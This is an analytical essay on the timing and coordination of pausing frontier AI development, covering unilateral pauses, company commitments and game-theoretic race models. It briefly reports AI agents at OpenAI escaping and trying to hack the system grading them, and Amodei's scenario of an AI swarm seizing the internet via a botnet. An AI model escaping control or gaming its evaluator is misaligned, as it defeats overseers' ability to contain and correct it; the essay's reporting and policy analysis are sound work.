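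He argues for acting early because of what would happen if developers tried to slow down in the middle of a rapid acceleration. He thinks security at the leading companies is so weak that a powerful model held back for safety and the methods for building it might well leak or be stolen. The people in charge might also fail to notice that things were going wrong.

In terms of the formula, Christiano worries that the doubling time will shrink before people have reduced the other numbers. Slowing now keeps the doubling time long while they do so. If capability later doubles every month, a developer that has learned to test every two weeks and stop within a week needs a factor of about 3.4, while one with today's three-month delay would need 16. But a slower pace doesn't by itself produce better tests or security, because companies could spend the extra months on products.

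One can accept this argument while doubting his forecast. Someone who sees a 5 percent chance of superintelligence within a year should still want a working way to slow or stop AI development, because building one takes time. That person has much less reason to accept a costly slowdown this year.

### The case for waiting

The main argument against stopping early is that researchers learn less from weak models. Some opponents of a pause think much of the alignment theory written before capable language models existed was wrong and led the field into dead ends. Others reply that the early writers got some important things right. Either way, some problems are hard to study before they appear. For example, researchers could not measure how often models recognise safety tests until models could recognise them.

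An early halt might also use up political will. After two years without a catastrophe, voters and investors may decide it was a false alarm and refuse a second halt when the danger is closer. Carlsmith replies that a first halt could make a second one easier. This is also plausible, and there is no good evidence yet on which effect is larger. Developers might also catch up quickly once the halt ended.

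The weight of these arguments depends on the chance of missing the later stopping point. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent with an early stop, 10 percent with a successful late stop, because researchers would have better models to study, and 50 percent if developers miss the late stop and carry on. Aiming for the late stop is then better only if the chance of missing it is below 25 percent. That seems achievable with a doubling time of seven months and an agreement already in place, but not with a doubling time of one month and no agreement.

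Slowing down avoids part of this trade-off. If developers lengthened a one-month doubling time to two months, the factor would fall from 16 to 5.7. Researchers would still get better models to study, and governments would not have to win support for a complete halt so early.

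## What one developer can achieve by stopping alone

Any developer can stop without its rivals' agreement and with little legal risk. According to Lawfare, the part of US antitrust law that might prohibit a joint pause applies only to agreements between companies. But rivals can carry on, so stopping alone helps only if it allows time for useful safety work or leads others to slow down too.

### Promises to stop

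Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause training whenever its models became too capable for its safety measures, whatever its rivals were doing. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz quotes a complaint by Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, that the new version abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about the risk.

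Anthropic objects to stopping alone because of who would lead afterwards. In *When AI builds itself*, it warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only lets the least cautious developers catch up. This is a serious argument, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The main change since then is that keeping the promise might soon have required a sacrifice.

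OpenAI's 2018 charter commits it to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project with similar values that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI decides which projects qualify. However, its 2025 safety framework lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, and it would have to announce the adjustment publicly.

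A clause like this makes each developer's safeguards depend on the least careful developer. If five developers had one, a single reckless release by one of them would allow the other four to relax their rules. Each of the four could truthfully say that its own change added little to the existing danger, even if the four changes together added a lot.

Some leaders have offered to stop if everyone else does. Shapira's *Special Report* plays a January 2026 interview in which Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every other company and country did the same. "I think so," he replied, adding that the coordination would be hard. In March, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* (2026), protesters planned to ask the companies for a formal commitment to this. Anthropic had expressed interest, but its new policy did not go that far. Tech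 Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* calls Anthropic's version "a pledge that never has to be kept". A company risks little by making such an offer while at least one other party is sure to refuse.

### What companies have done

OpenAI has stopped some training. It paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks after its agents escaped in July, and Rodriguez describes a pause of a few weeks in its biggest training run after it found that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. OpenAI used that time to tighten security and run more safety tests. The decision was expensive, but it didn't settle whether Astra was safe. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell, and the company released the model anyway.

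OpenAI's restrictions on Astra work in August also had little effect on the company's overall pace. Its researchers moved to other models, so the net reduction in computing was only about 9 percent of what Astra-class models had been using.

Anthropic has mostly held models back, which is not the same as halting development. *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company kept Mythos from general release for four months. In a post that Tech Trenches quotes, Amodei says he thinks this probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", though that loss was commercial.

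Anthropic's delay in November came closer to a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

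Anthropic combined the delay with security work. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from capability work to safety and security, and that more than 100 others were moving. Anthropic also started training sensitive models on isolated computers and fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. It will extend the delay if its security isn't good enough by January. Smaller experiments continue, however, and Amodei expects them to make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time.

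Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Tech Trenches points out that the company decides what counts as such research and what counts as safety work, which is exempt. Outsiders also cannot check the longer delay, since Anthropic is the only source for both the original start date and the new one. Tech Trenches still believes that some delay occurred, because the company had already mentioned one of more than a month in its stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

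Customers lost little. Anthropic released some newer models on November 9, though it held others back from general release until it had better filters against misuse. Its shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the delay made headlines, perhaps partly because index funds had to buy them that day. So the evidence that a company can afford to stop is still weak, especially since six weeks without a new pretraining run is much easier to bear than six months without a new product.

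### Alexander's case against stopping alone

In autumn 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, started a long argument with a post called *Against SURA*. SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Alexander defines it as the view that companies that take alignment seriously must stop whether or not the race continues without them. On this view, employees who take alignment seriously should quit, even if they work on it, and countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if others, such as China, keep going.

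Alexander does want AI development to stop. In March, Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* made fun of opponents who treat every proposal for a mutual pause as a call for a unilateral one. A global pause, which he calls Plan A, is still his first choice. He doubts it will happen, so he wants to protect a fallback, Plan C.

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) summarises the fallback, Plan C, in four steps. The careful companies race to widen their lead over the careless ones. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree to pause among themselves. They then put all their effort into making one AI safe and release it just before the others catch up. This is like the surgical pause, except that several companies may pause together. If the careful companies have already stopped, they have no lead to use and can't carry out Plan C.

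#### Would the careless take over?

Alexander's first premise is that a careful company's exit leaves the race to the careless. How much this matters depends on how much safer the careful company is and how likely it was to get there first. Let f be the chance that the careful company would have been first. Let C be the risk of catastrophe if it is, R the risk if a rival is, and H the risk if everyone halts. If stopping alone raises the chance of a general halt by p, and otherwise hands the race to rivals, it lowers the overall risk when

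p × (R − H) > f × (R − C).

Suppose the risk is 30 percent if the careful company is first, 40 percent if a rival is first, and 10 percent if there is a general halt. If the careful company would otherwise be certain to be first, stopping is justified only if it raises the chance of a general halt by at least 33 percentage points. If the company would have only an even chance of being first, an increase of 17 points is enough. If it is no safer than its rivals, any increase justifies stopping. But if its own risk is only 10 percent and it would have an even chance of being first, stopping has to raise the chance of a halt by 50 points.

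Much of the disagreement is therefore about Plan C. Alexander puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 25 percent, and he thinks a really good version of Plan C would work more than 90 percent of the time. He got the second figure by cutting the 25 percent risk to a little under half, because a well-executed plan would be much better than what he expects to happen. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, finds it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months.

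Mowshowitz is less certain than Habryka but sees several ways for Plan C to fail. The alignment methods might not work. The companies might carry out good methods badly, which he thinks likely given how they operate now. Even if they succeeded, their plans for using the resulting AI might still end in disaster. If he's right, a careful company may be only slightly safer than a careless one, so little safety would be lost if it stopped.

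#### Would stopping make a global halt more likely?

Alexander also thinks SURA makes the global pause it is meant to bring about less likely, which would make p negative. Mowshowitz expects the opposite effect when someone stops or quits in the ordinary way. He thinks people who leave a leading company and publicly call its work dangerous obviously raise awareness, and that the only real dispute is how much.

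There is little direct evidence of what one developer can achieve by stopping alone, because no leading company has stopped for good and given others the chance to follow. Anthropic's delay was a small test, and OpenAI responded within hours. According to UA.News, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. The proposal is significant, but limits on a future system don't delay anything OpenAI is training now.

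Companies copy one another's safety practices when it helps them hire. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes a passage from Amodei's essay about asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, other companies become much more interested in that practice. A pause might spread in the same way, although a rival would have to give up far more to pause than to adopt most of the practices that have spread so far.

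It is less clear that a company has to lead to have this influence. Calvin's list of complaints includes a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Mowshowitz replies that a company can also set an example from second place, and that racing for first encourages others to race. A company in second place still has customers, researchers and access to governments. It loses the option of pausing while ahead, but that matters only if its lead would ever have been large enough to use.

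#### Would quitting help?

An individual employee can easily quit but would struggle to make their company stop development. Alexander wants people who take alignment seriously to stay, because Plan C depends on companies being full of them when the critical pause comes. If the tenth of a company's staff who would push for that pause all quit now, there may be nobody left to ask for it.

But an employee who stays usually helps the company move faster. Capability researchers are employed to do exactly that, and their presence at some later meeting is worth much less than that of someone who runs safety tests. So SURA's demand that both capability and alignment researchers leave is hard to defend on strategic grounds, unless the publicity from alignment researchers quitting is worth more than their work, as it might be for a few well-known ones.

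### Whether the careful companies may race at all

Some objections to Plan C would stand even if it worked fairly well. Mowshowitz thinks it is wrong to help build something that might kill everyone, and he rejects the excuse that someone else would build it anyway. He accepts that the balance of harms and benefits might eventually outweigh this objection. He also agrees with Alexander that much of the hope for a good outcome may lie with Plan C, which he considers Alexander's best point, but he wants the people carrying it out to admit what they are doing.

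Buterin bases his objection on Alexander's own earlier writing, which praised "asymmetric" weapons, meaning ones that work better for people who are right. The main example is logical debate, which favours true conclusions, whereas violence works equally well for anyone. Buterin argues that racing to build powerful AI before the bad people do is a symmetric weapon, because almost every developer can believe that it is the good one. If they all reason this way, they all race, and the careful ones help create the danger they meant to prevent.

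Buterin also thinks Plan C depends on too small a coalition, because it is designed for a few companies in one region and everyone else has to hope those companies are as wise as they believe they are. He says he has only medium confidence in all of this, and that anyone more confident about where AI is heading is "totally crazy".

Alexander replied with comparisons, which *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes at length. He thinks war is evil, but he wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender unilaterally. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but he wouldn't ask one to do it while its enemies keep theirs. He had first proposed win-win bargains, and he denies that people should pressure the better side to give up when such bargains fail.

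Ben Pace answers with different comparisons. In one, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the government of Mexico, so a group of citizens builds an army to overthrow it first, planning to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too. In another, an AI safety company starts building a doomsday device on the grounds that a competitor is already building one and the company's own people are more upstanding.

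The two sets of comparisons differ in whether the better side's success is itself dangerous. A Ukrainian victory wouldn't risk killing the Ukrainians' own allies, but a careful company's superintelligence might kill everybody. Alexander's comparisons therefore fit if careful developers are very likely to build it safely, and Pace's fit if they probably won't. The moral question doesn't depend only on the risk, because Buterin's worry about who gets to decide would remain even if the risk were low.

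### A pause that ends if nobody follows

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving says he thinks Alexander argued against a weak version of a unilateral pause. Irving proposes that one leading company announce that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments. The company would keep its staff and move them to alignment research and to products based on existing models. If other companies didn't pause in response, it would resume training.

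A company that pauses alone can define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, which makes it much quicker to start than a joint pause that every company must interpret the same way. The company would then work with other companies and governments to strengthen the definition and bring it closer to what the others do.

A temporary pause that fails to start a general halt adds much less risk than a permanent stop that fails. In the earlier example, the careful company has a 30 percent risk and an even chance of being first, and the overall risk is 35 percent if it carries on. Suppose that a failed pause of a couple of months cuts its chance of being first from 50 to 40 percent, which raises the overall risk to 36 percent. A successful pause would lower the overall risk to 10 percent, so the pause is worth trying if it has more than about a 4 percent chance (1 ÷ 26) of starting a general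 halt. A permanent exit by the same company needed a 17 percent chance.

A temporary pause answers Alexander's first premise well and protects most of Plan C. Its weakness is that if the company announces it will resume after eight weeks unless others join, a rival's easiest course is to keep training and wait for the pause to end. The pause then has to work by embarrassing the rival, or by alarming governments and the rival's own staff.

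Irving thinks it is no easier to get a company to promise "we will pause if you do" than to get it to pause first. The company would later have to judge, on ambiguous evidence, whether the condition had been met, and he doesn't think companies tend to act on that kind of evidence. For example, Anthropic could read OpenAI's response to Amodei as a first step towards a joint slowdown or as a way to avoid one, and would have commercial reasons to prefer the second reading.

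Irving's own plan needs a similar judgement, because the company has to decide whether enough others have followed for it to stay paused. But by then it has already paused, and others have had the chance to see that a leading company was serious. With a conditional promise, the company may never pause, so others may never get that chance.

As in Irving's plan, Anthropic chose the terms of its November delay, moved people to safety work and kept selling its products. Unlike in Irving's plan, Anthropic will resume when it is satisfied with its own security, whatever other developers do. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". The delay was therefore never an invitation for other developers to join it in stopping, although Amodei does want a law that would slow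 every US developer.

### Spending a lead on safety

If a company's rivals won't stop too, it can still use its lead to do safety work, as in a surgical pause. How much the company gains depends on how long its lead is and how quickly safety work reduces the risk.

In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), CA23 thinks Anthropic's real intention is to race to the most capable AI it believes it can control, pause to "burn its lead" on alignment research, then go on to superintelligence and gamble on a pivotal act. In the strategy's favour, CA23 says that it is one of the few plans anyone has laid out in full, and that it might be the best one if the risk of misalignment is negligible. CA23 adds that Anthropic's commercial success gives it influence over policy, and that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

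But CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead when the time comes. That is much shorter than the 6 to 12 months in Habryka's exchange with Alexander, and also shorter than Amodei's "few months". Public models are a poor guide to which estimate is right, because companies keep their strongest models to themselves for a while. If the lead is under a month, a six-week delay would more than use it up, unless smaller experiments made up the difference.

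To see how much the length of a stop matters, suppose the risk of going on to superintelligence starts at 40 percent and each year of safety work at the stopping level halves it. After m months, the risk is 40 × 2^(−m/12) percent. The table uses a one-month lead for a single company and, for all US companies together, the two estimates of the US lead over China from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy.

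| Who pauses | Months available | Risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 40% |
| One company, a month ahead | 1 | 38% |
| All US companies, if China keeps its present pace | 7 | 27% |
| All US companies, if China gets no more help from their work | 13.5 | 18% |

A single company's pause removes about 2 percentage points of risk. That is a lot for a month's delay if everyone's life is at stake, but less than people usually hope for when they talk about solving alignment before going further. When all US companies pause together, they remove 13 to 22 points, because their nearest rival is much further behind.

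They would still fall well short of safety. In this example it takes more than five years to cut the risk from 40 percent to 1 percent. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, makes the same point against Amodei, who has written that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks this would require many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the US is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the US resume as slowly as it could without losing.

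AI help would speed up safety research, so a month of it might achieve more than it does today. If the research went five times faster, the one-month pause would reduce the risk to 30 percent instead of 38. But the rival may get the same help. If AI made the rival five times faster too, it would close a month's gap in about six days. The company would do only an ordinary month's worth of safety work in that time, so the two effects would cancel out. The company benefits only if AI speeds up its safety research more than it speeds up the rival's capability research.

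Rodriguez describes the case in which only the rival has automated its research. Today, a company that pauses for a month lets its competitors gain about a month. A competitor whose AI could do all of its AI research might make several months' progress in that time and keep getting faster. A company that plans to use its lead to pause later should therefore expect less time than the same lead would give it now.

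### Why a follower slows when the leader does

The difference between 7 and 13.5 months in the table comes from what Chinese companies gain by being behind. ChinaTalk calls this drafting, after the way a cyclist meets less wind by riding close behind another. In December 2026 it estimated that China was 6 to 7 months behind the US and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting.

One way a follower can benefit from the leader's work is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A follower can also copy methods that the leader has shown to work, without repeating the experiments that failed. It can buy training data and the simulated tasks used in reinforcement learning for much less once they are a few months old. It can also use stolen secrets and ideas that researchers share at parties.

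Leading US companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress calculates that this alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation shortens it by about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole shortens it by a little more. It also thinks the real US lead is perhaps two months longer than public releases suggest, because US companies hold back their best models while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

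If all US companies stopped today, Chinese companies would probably take between seven and 14 months to reach the American level. At their present speed they would need about seven months, but part of that speed comes from new US models, which would stop appearing. If they had to rely entirely on their own computing power, they would need 13 or 14 months, but they could still learn from existing US models. Once they had caught up, they would have to make each further advance on their own.

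Followers don't slow down in this way when just one US company stops. Chinese companies can follow the others, and a US rival that is a month behind has plenty of computing power and talent. So the follower's slowdown is mainly a reason for the leading US companies to stop together. It also makes a short joint slowdown less risky for the US than many people assume. Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, argues that a month's slowdown wouldn't lose the lead to China, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could begin one without an international agreement. According to a reply to his post, a US model first exceeded the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on Epoch AI's capability index exactly six months before Kimi's release on October 23.

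Slowing down would lose less of the lead than stopping, because each step in capability takes a multiple of the computing that the last one took. A 16-fold computing advantage is four doublings, so if it gives a lead of 13 months, each doubling adds a little over three months. If US companies gave up half of the computing they use for capability research, their advantage would fall to eightfold and their lead without drafting to just under ten months. If they gave up three quarters, that lead would still be about six and a half months. If drafting continued to cut the lead in half, the actual gaps would be about five months and three months.

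ChinaTalk examines limits on resources of this kind and longer delays before release, but not a complete stop. It concludes that under resource limits the US would lose a significant part of its lead, but probably not all of it. If companies kept developing models but held each one back for six more months, China might stay about as far behind as before, because it would be learning from older models. This delay wouldn't stop the most capable models from getting more dangerous.

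These estimates rest on scarce evidence about how much distillation helps, and much of that evidence comes from experiments with a single Chinese company's models. US companies are also making distillation harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that hiding its models' full reasoning, along with other measures, has cut the data distillers can collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around this. If such measures work, China is already gaining less from US models, so a US stop would slow it less.

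Distillation is also hardest to block in coding, where it may matter most. A company can hide a model's reasoning, but people who use the model to write software still see what it does, and a follower can check the code by running it. ChinaTalk finds that China has gained the most from following the US in this kind of work, and that the gap between them is smallest there. A follower with good enough coding models could begin to automate its own research, which would make it much less dependent on a leader.

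Theft could also end the lead overnight, so security work such as Anthropic's has to come before a company relies on its lead.

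## Getting rivals to stop together

When several leading developers stop at once, they gain far more time than one company could alone, but each has to believe that the others will stop. Rodriguez describes the pressure against going first: every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. Whether a joint stop is possible depends largely on how dangerous the developers think racing is, though many people conclude that it is impossible.

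### How beliefs about risk change the choice

Suppose two developers each choose whether to stop or race. If both stop, each gets 6. If only one races and there is no disaster, the racer gets 10 and the other gets 1. If both race and there is no disaster, each gets 5. In a disaster both lose 20 and get nothing else, no matter who caused it.

Suppose two developers put the chance of disaster at 5 percent if one races and 10 percent if both do, and each values a disaster at −20. Without a disaster, a developer gets 10 from racing alone, 1 from stopping while the other races, and 5 if both race. Stopping together gives each of them 6. If one stops, the other does better by racing, which is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5. If one races, stopping is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.05 to the other, and racing is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5. Racing is better in both cases, so both race and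 get 2.5 instead of the 6 they would get by stopping together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If the two chances rise to 20 and 25 percent, racing alone is worth only 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, so a developer that is sure its rival will stop does better by stopping too. If the rival races, stopping is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 20 = −3.2 and racing is worth 0.75 × 5 − 0.25 × 20 = −1.25, so the developer races. This is an assurance game, in which neither side wants a race but each will join one if it expects the other to race. With these numbers, a developer should stop if it sees a roughly even chance that its rival will.

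If the chances are 20 and 40 percent, racing against a rival who also races is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 20 = −5. That is worse than the −3.2 from stopping, so each developer stops whether or not the other does.

| Chance of disaster if one races / both race | Race alone | Stop alone | Both race | Both stop | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 10% | 8.5 | −0.05 | 2.5 | 6 | Race |
| 20% / 25% | 4 | −3.2 | −1.25 | 6 | Stop if the other will |
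| 20% / 40% | 4 | −3.2 | −5 | 6 | Stop |

A developer whose rival has stopped should stop too if being the only racer would create a risk above about 13 percent. If the rival is racing, the choice depends on how much a second racer adds to the danger. When one racer already creates a 20 percent risk, stopping is better only if a second would raise the total above about 33 percent. So people can sincerely believe that AI is very dangerous and still race, if they think someone else will build it anyway.

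The two sides may also disagree about the risk. Suppose one developer believes the 5 and 10 percent figures while the other believes 20 and 25 percent. The optimist races regardless, and the worried developer expects this and races too, so convincing only one side of the danger is not enough.

The example assumes that losing the race is much better than a disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes instead that the follower faces certain doom, and concludes that nations will rationally race even at the risk of extinction. If a developer left behind in the example gets −20 instead of 1, racing becomes the best response to a racing rival even when the risk of disaster is 20 or 40 percent. Two developers that trusted each other would still prefer to stop, but each would have to be about 88 percent sure that the other would stop too.

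The same paper proposes a solution in which the winner promises the loser a share of the prize. In the 5 and 10 percent case, suppose a lone racer has to hand over 3 of its 10. Racing alone is then worth 5.65, less than the 6 from stopping together, and stopping alone is worth 2.8, more than the 2.5 from joining the race. Each developer would therefore stop whatever the other does. However, the loser has to trust the winner to keep its promise, and it might be impossible to force a winner with a decisive advantage to do so.

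### Racing to the precipice

Developers can also stay in a race and spend less effort on safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple model of this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and µ, with all values equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working as intended and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

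A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds. The enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners, because giving up all safety adds only 1 point to a team's score.

Each team picks the safety level that is best for it, given what the others choose. Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If all n teams have a safety level s and one of them cuts it by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than another team winning. But it would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases the cut only adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore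 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

The formulas for all three states of knowledge give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

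More teams and more enmity both make disaster more likely, so Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams, sharing discoveries and building trust. Surprisingly, disaster also becomes more likely when teams know each other's capabilities. In that case, the leader sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, which is 1, its safety level is 0.3, giving it a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster. Halving the enmity would double its safety level to 0.6.

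There are exceptions. If skill matters little and enmity is low, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the risk. With µ at 4 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers it from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team is less likely to win against four others.

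Any joint stop would need outside evaluators, and the result about knowledge doesn't necessarily count against using them. In this model, teams either know or don't know who is ahead, and they have no agreement that anyone could check. Evaluators could confirm that a company has stopped without telling its rivals how good its best AI system is. Publishing how fast a company is improving, as METR did with Anthropic, is closer to revealing who is ahead, which is the danger in the model.

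### When a pause serves a country's own interest

Armstrong and colleagues never let a disaster count as worse than losing to a hated rival. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, remove that limit. Their preprint, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, models two countries that each pause or race towards superintelligence. A country gets 1 if it wins safely. Four quantities determine its best choice:

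- The capability gap is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A country that loses the race safely gets 1 − W, so at 1 the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, falls on both countries and can be greater than the value of winning.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, reflects doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. When it is high, neither a lead nor a sprint is likely to settle the race.

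Roussel and colleagues assume a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if a racing country wins. They chose this figure after looking at surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of disasters such as permanent loss of human control.

The model has four possible outcomes. In Safe Harmony, both countries fear catastrophe enough to pause. In Preemption, which includes the prisoner's dilemma, both race. In Trust, the assurance game, both want to pause together, but each fears that the other will take advantage of the pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

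A country should join a rival's pause if

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − exp(−B)) × q − 1,

where q is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and B is 0.15/σ. It should pause even while the rival races if

C ≥ (0.85 × W / 0.15) × (exp(B) − 1) × q − 1.

Suppose the countries are level, the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1. The two thresholds are then about 1.6 and 8.9. If a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both countries race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the outcome depends on trust, and above 8.9 both pause.

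If the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning, it will pause regardless of what its rival does once C passes about 1.4, but the laggard won't join until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values the result is Subversion, where the laggard sprints while the leader pauses, raising the laggard's chance of winning from 12 percent to 38 percent. A longer lead therefore makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing.

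A smaller prize makes a joint pause easier to reach. If W is 0.7 and the countries are level, a pause becomes possible once C reaches 0.8 instead of 1.6. Doubling σ to 0.2 has about the same effect.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see C as high. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures; the declaration on AI risk that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that November; and polling in which 64 percent of Americans opposed building superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This is good evidence that concern has spread but weaker evidence about what a government would give up, and most of the polling is American. Some of the team work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letter and is campaigning for a ban on superintelligence.

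### What these models leave out

In the Leuven model, one country eventually wins even when both pause, though it does so safely. At a safe stopping point, however, nobody gets the prize while the halt lasts, which might make a leader that expects to win less willing to stop.

Roussel and colleagues list other omissions themselves. Their model has two players who choose once and agree on how great the danger is. It treats each country as a single decision-maker, whereas a real president may care more about the next election. The race ends when one country builds superintelligence, although the loser might go on to build its own. Players also cannot choose to keep developing with more attention to safety, which is roughly what the companies proposed later in 2026.

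Cooperation may be easier when developers choose repeatedly than when they choose only once. Suppose the two developers in the 5 and 10 percent case make the same choice every few months, and each resumes racing if the other cheats. Ignoring the chance that a disaster ends the game, a developer that cheats gains 2.5 in the first round (8.5 instead of 6) and loses 3.5 in every later one (2.5 instead of 6). Cheating is then worthwhile only if few rounds remain or the other side is slow to notice. Superintelligence could create both conditions, because a developer that builds it in secret may not have to play another round.

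Nobody has measured the payoffs in these models, so they can't predict whether the US and China would stop. The models are more useful for working out what an agreement would have to change: beliefs about the danger, the size of the winner's advantage, or each side's confidence in the other.

### Offers to stop if others do

In its June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic offered to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A player in an assurance game should make this kind of offer.

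The offer did not define who counted as near the frontier, and nobody had a reliable way to verify that a rival had stopped. If five companies each promise to stop once they have proof that the other four have stopped, none of them will ever stop. They would need to agree on a common date to stop, or one of them would have to stop first, and unilateral stops are disputed.

A month later, employees of the leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which eventually had 1,386 signers. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the missing technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. It explained that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down on its own, and that the world has no way to slow everyone together.

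The signers include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI, and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps create common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. It is valuable in an assurance game, where a developer that privately wants to stop may race only because it thinks its rival doesn't want to. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, thought the idea would work only internationally and warned that a badly designed version could make things worse.

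OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. According to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Anthropic said its June research pointed to the same need for tools. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan say the request rests on three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be seriously risky, and an option to slow down is a good response.

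### Amodei's three steps

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier asked for tools to make a slowdown possible, and on September 12 he called for the slowdown itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, though without halting training. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He considers current models "an almost endless gold mine" of such insight, and believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

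Two things changed Amodei's mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the July escape at OpenAI, during which the agents also tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar aims could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

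He proposed three steps, which could overlap:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
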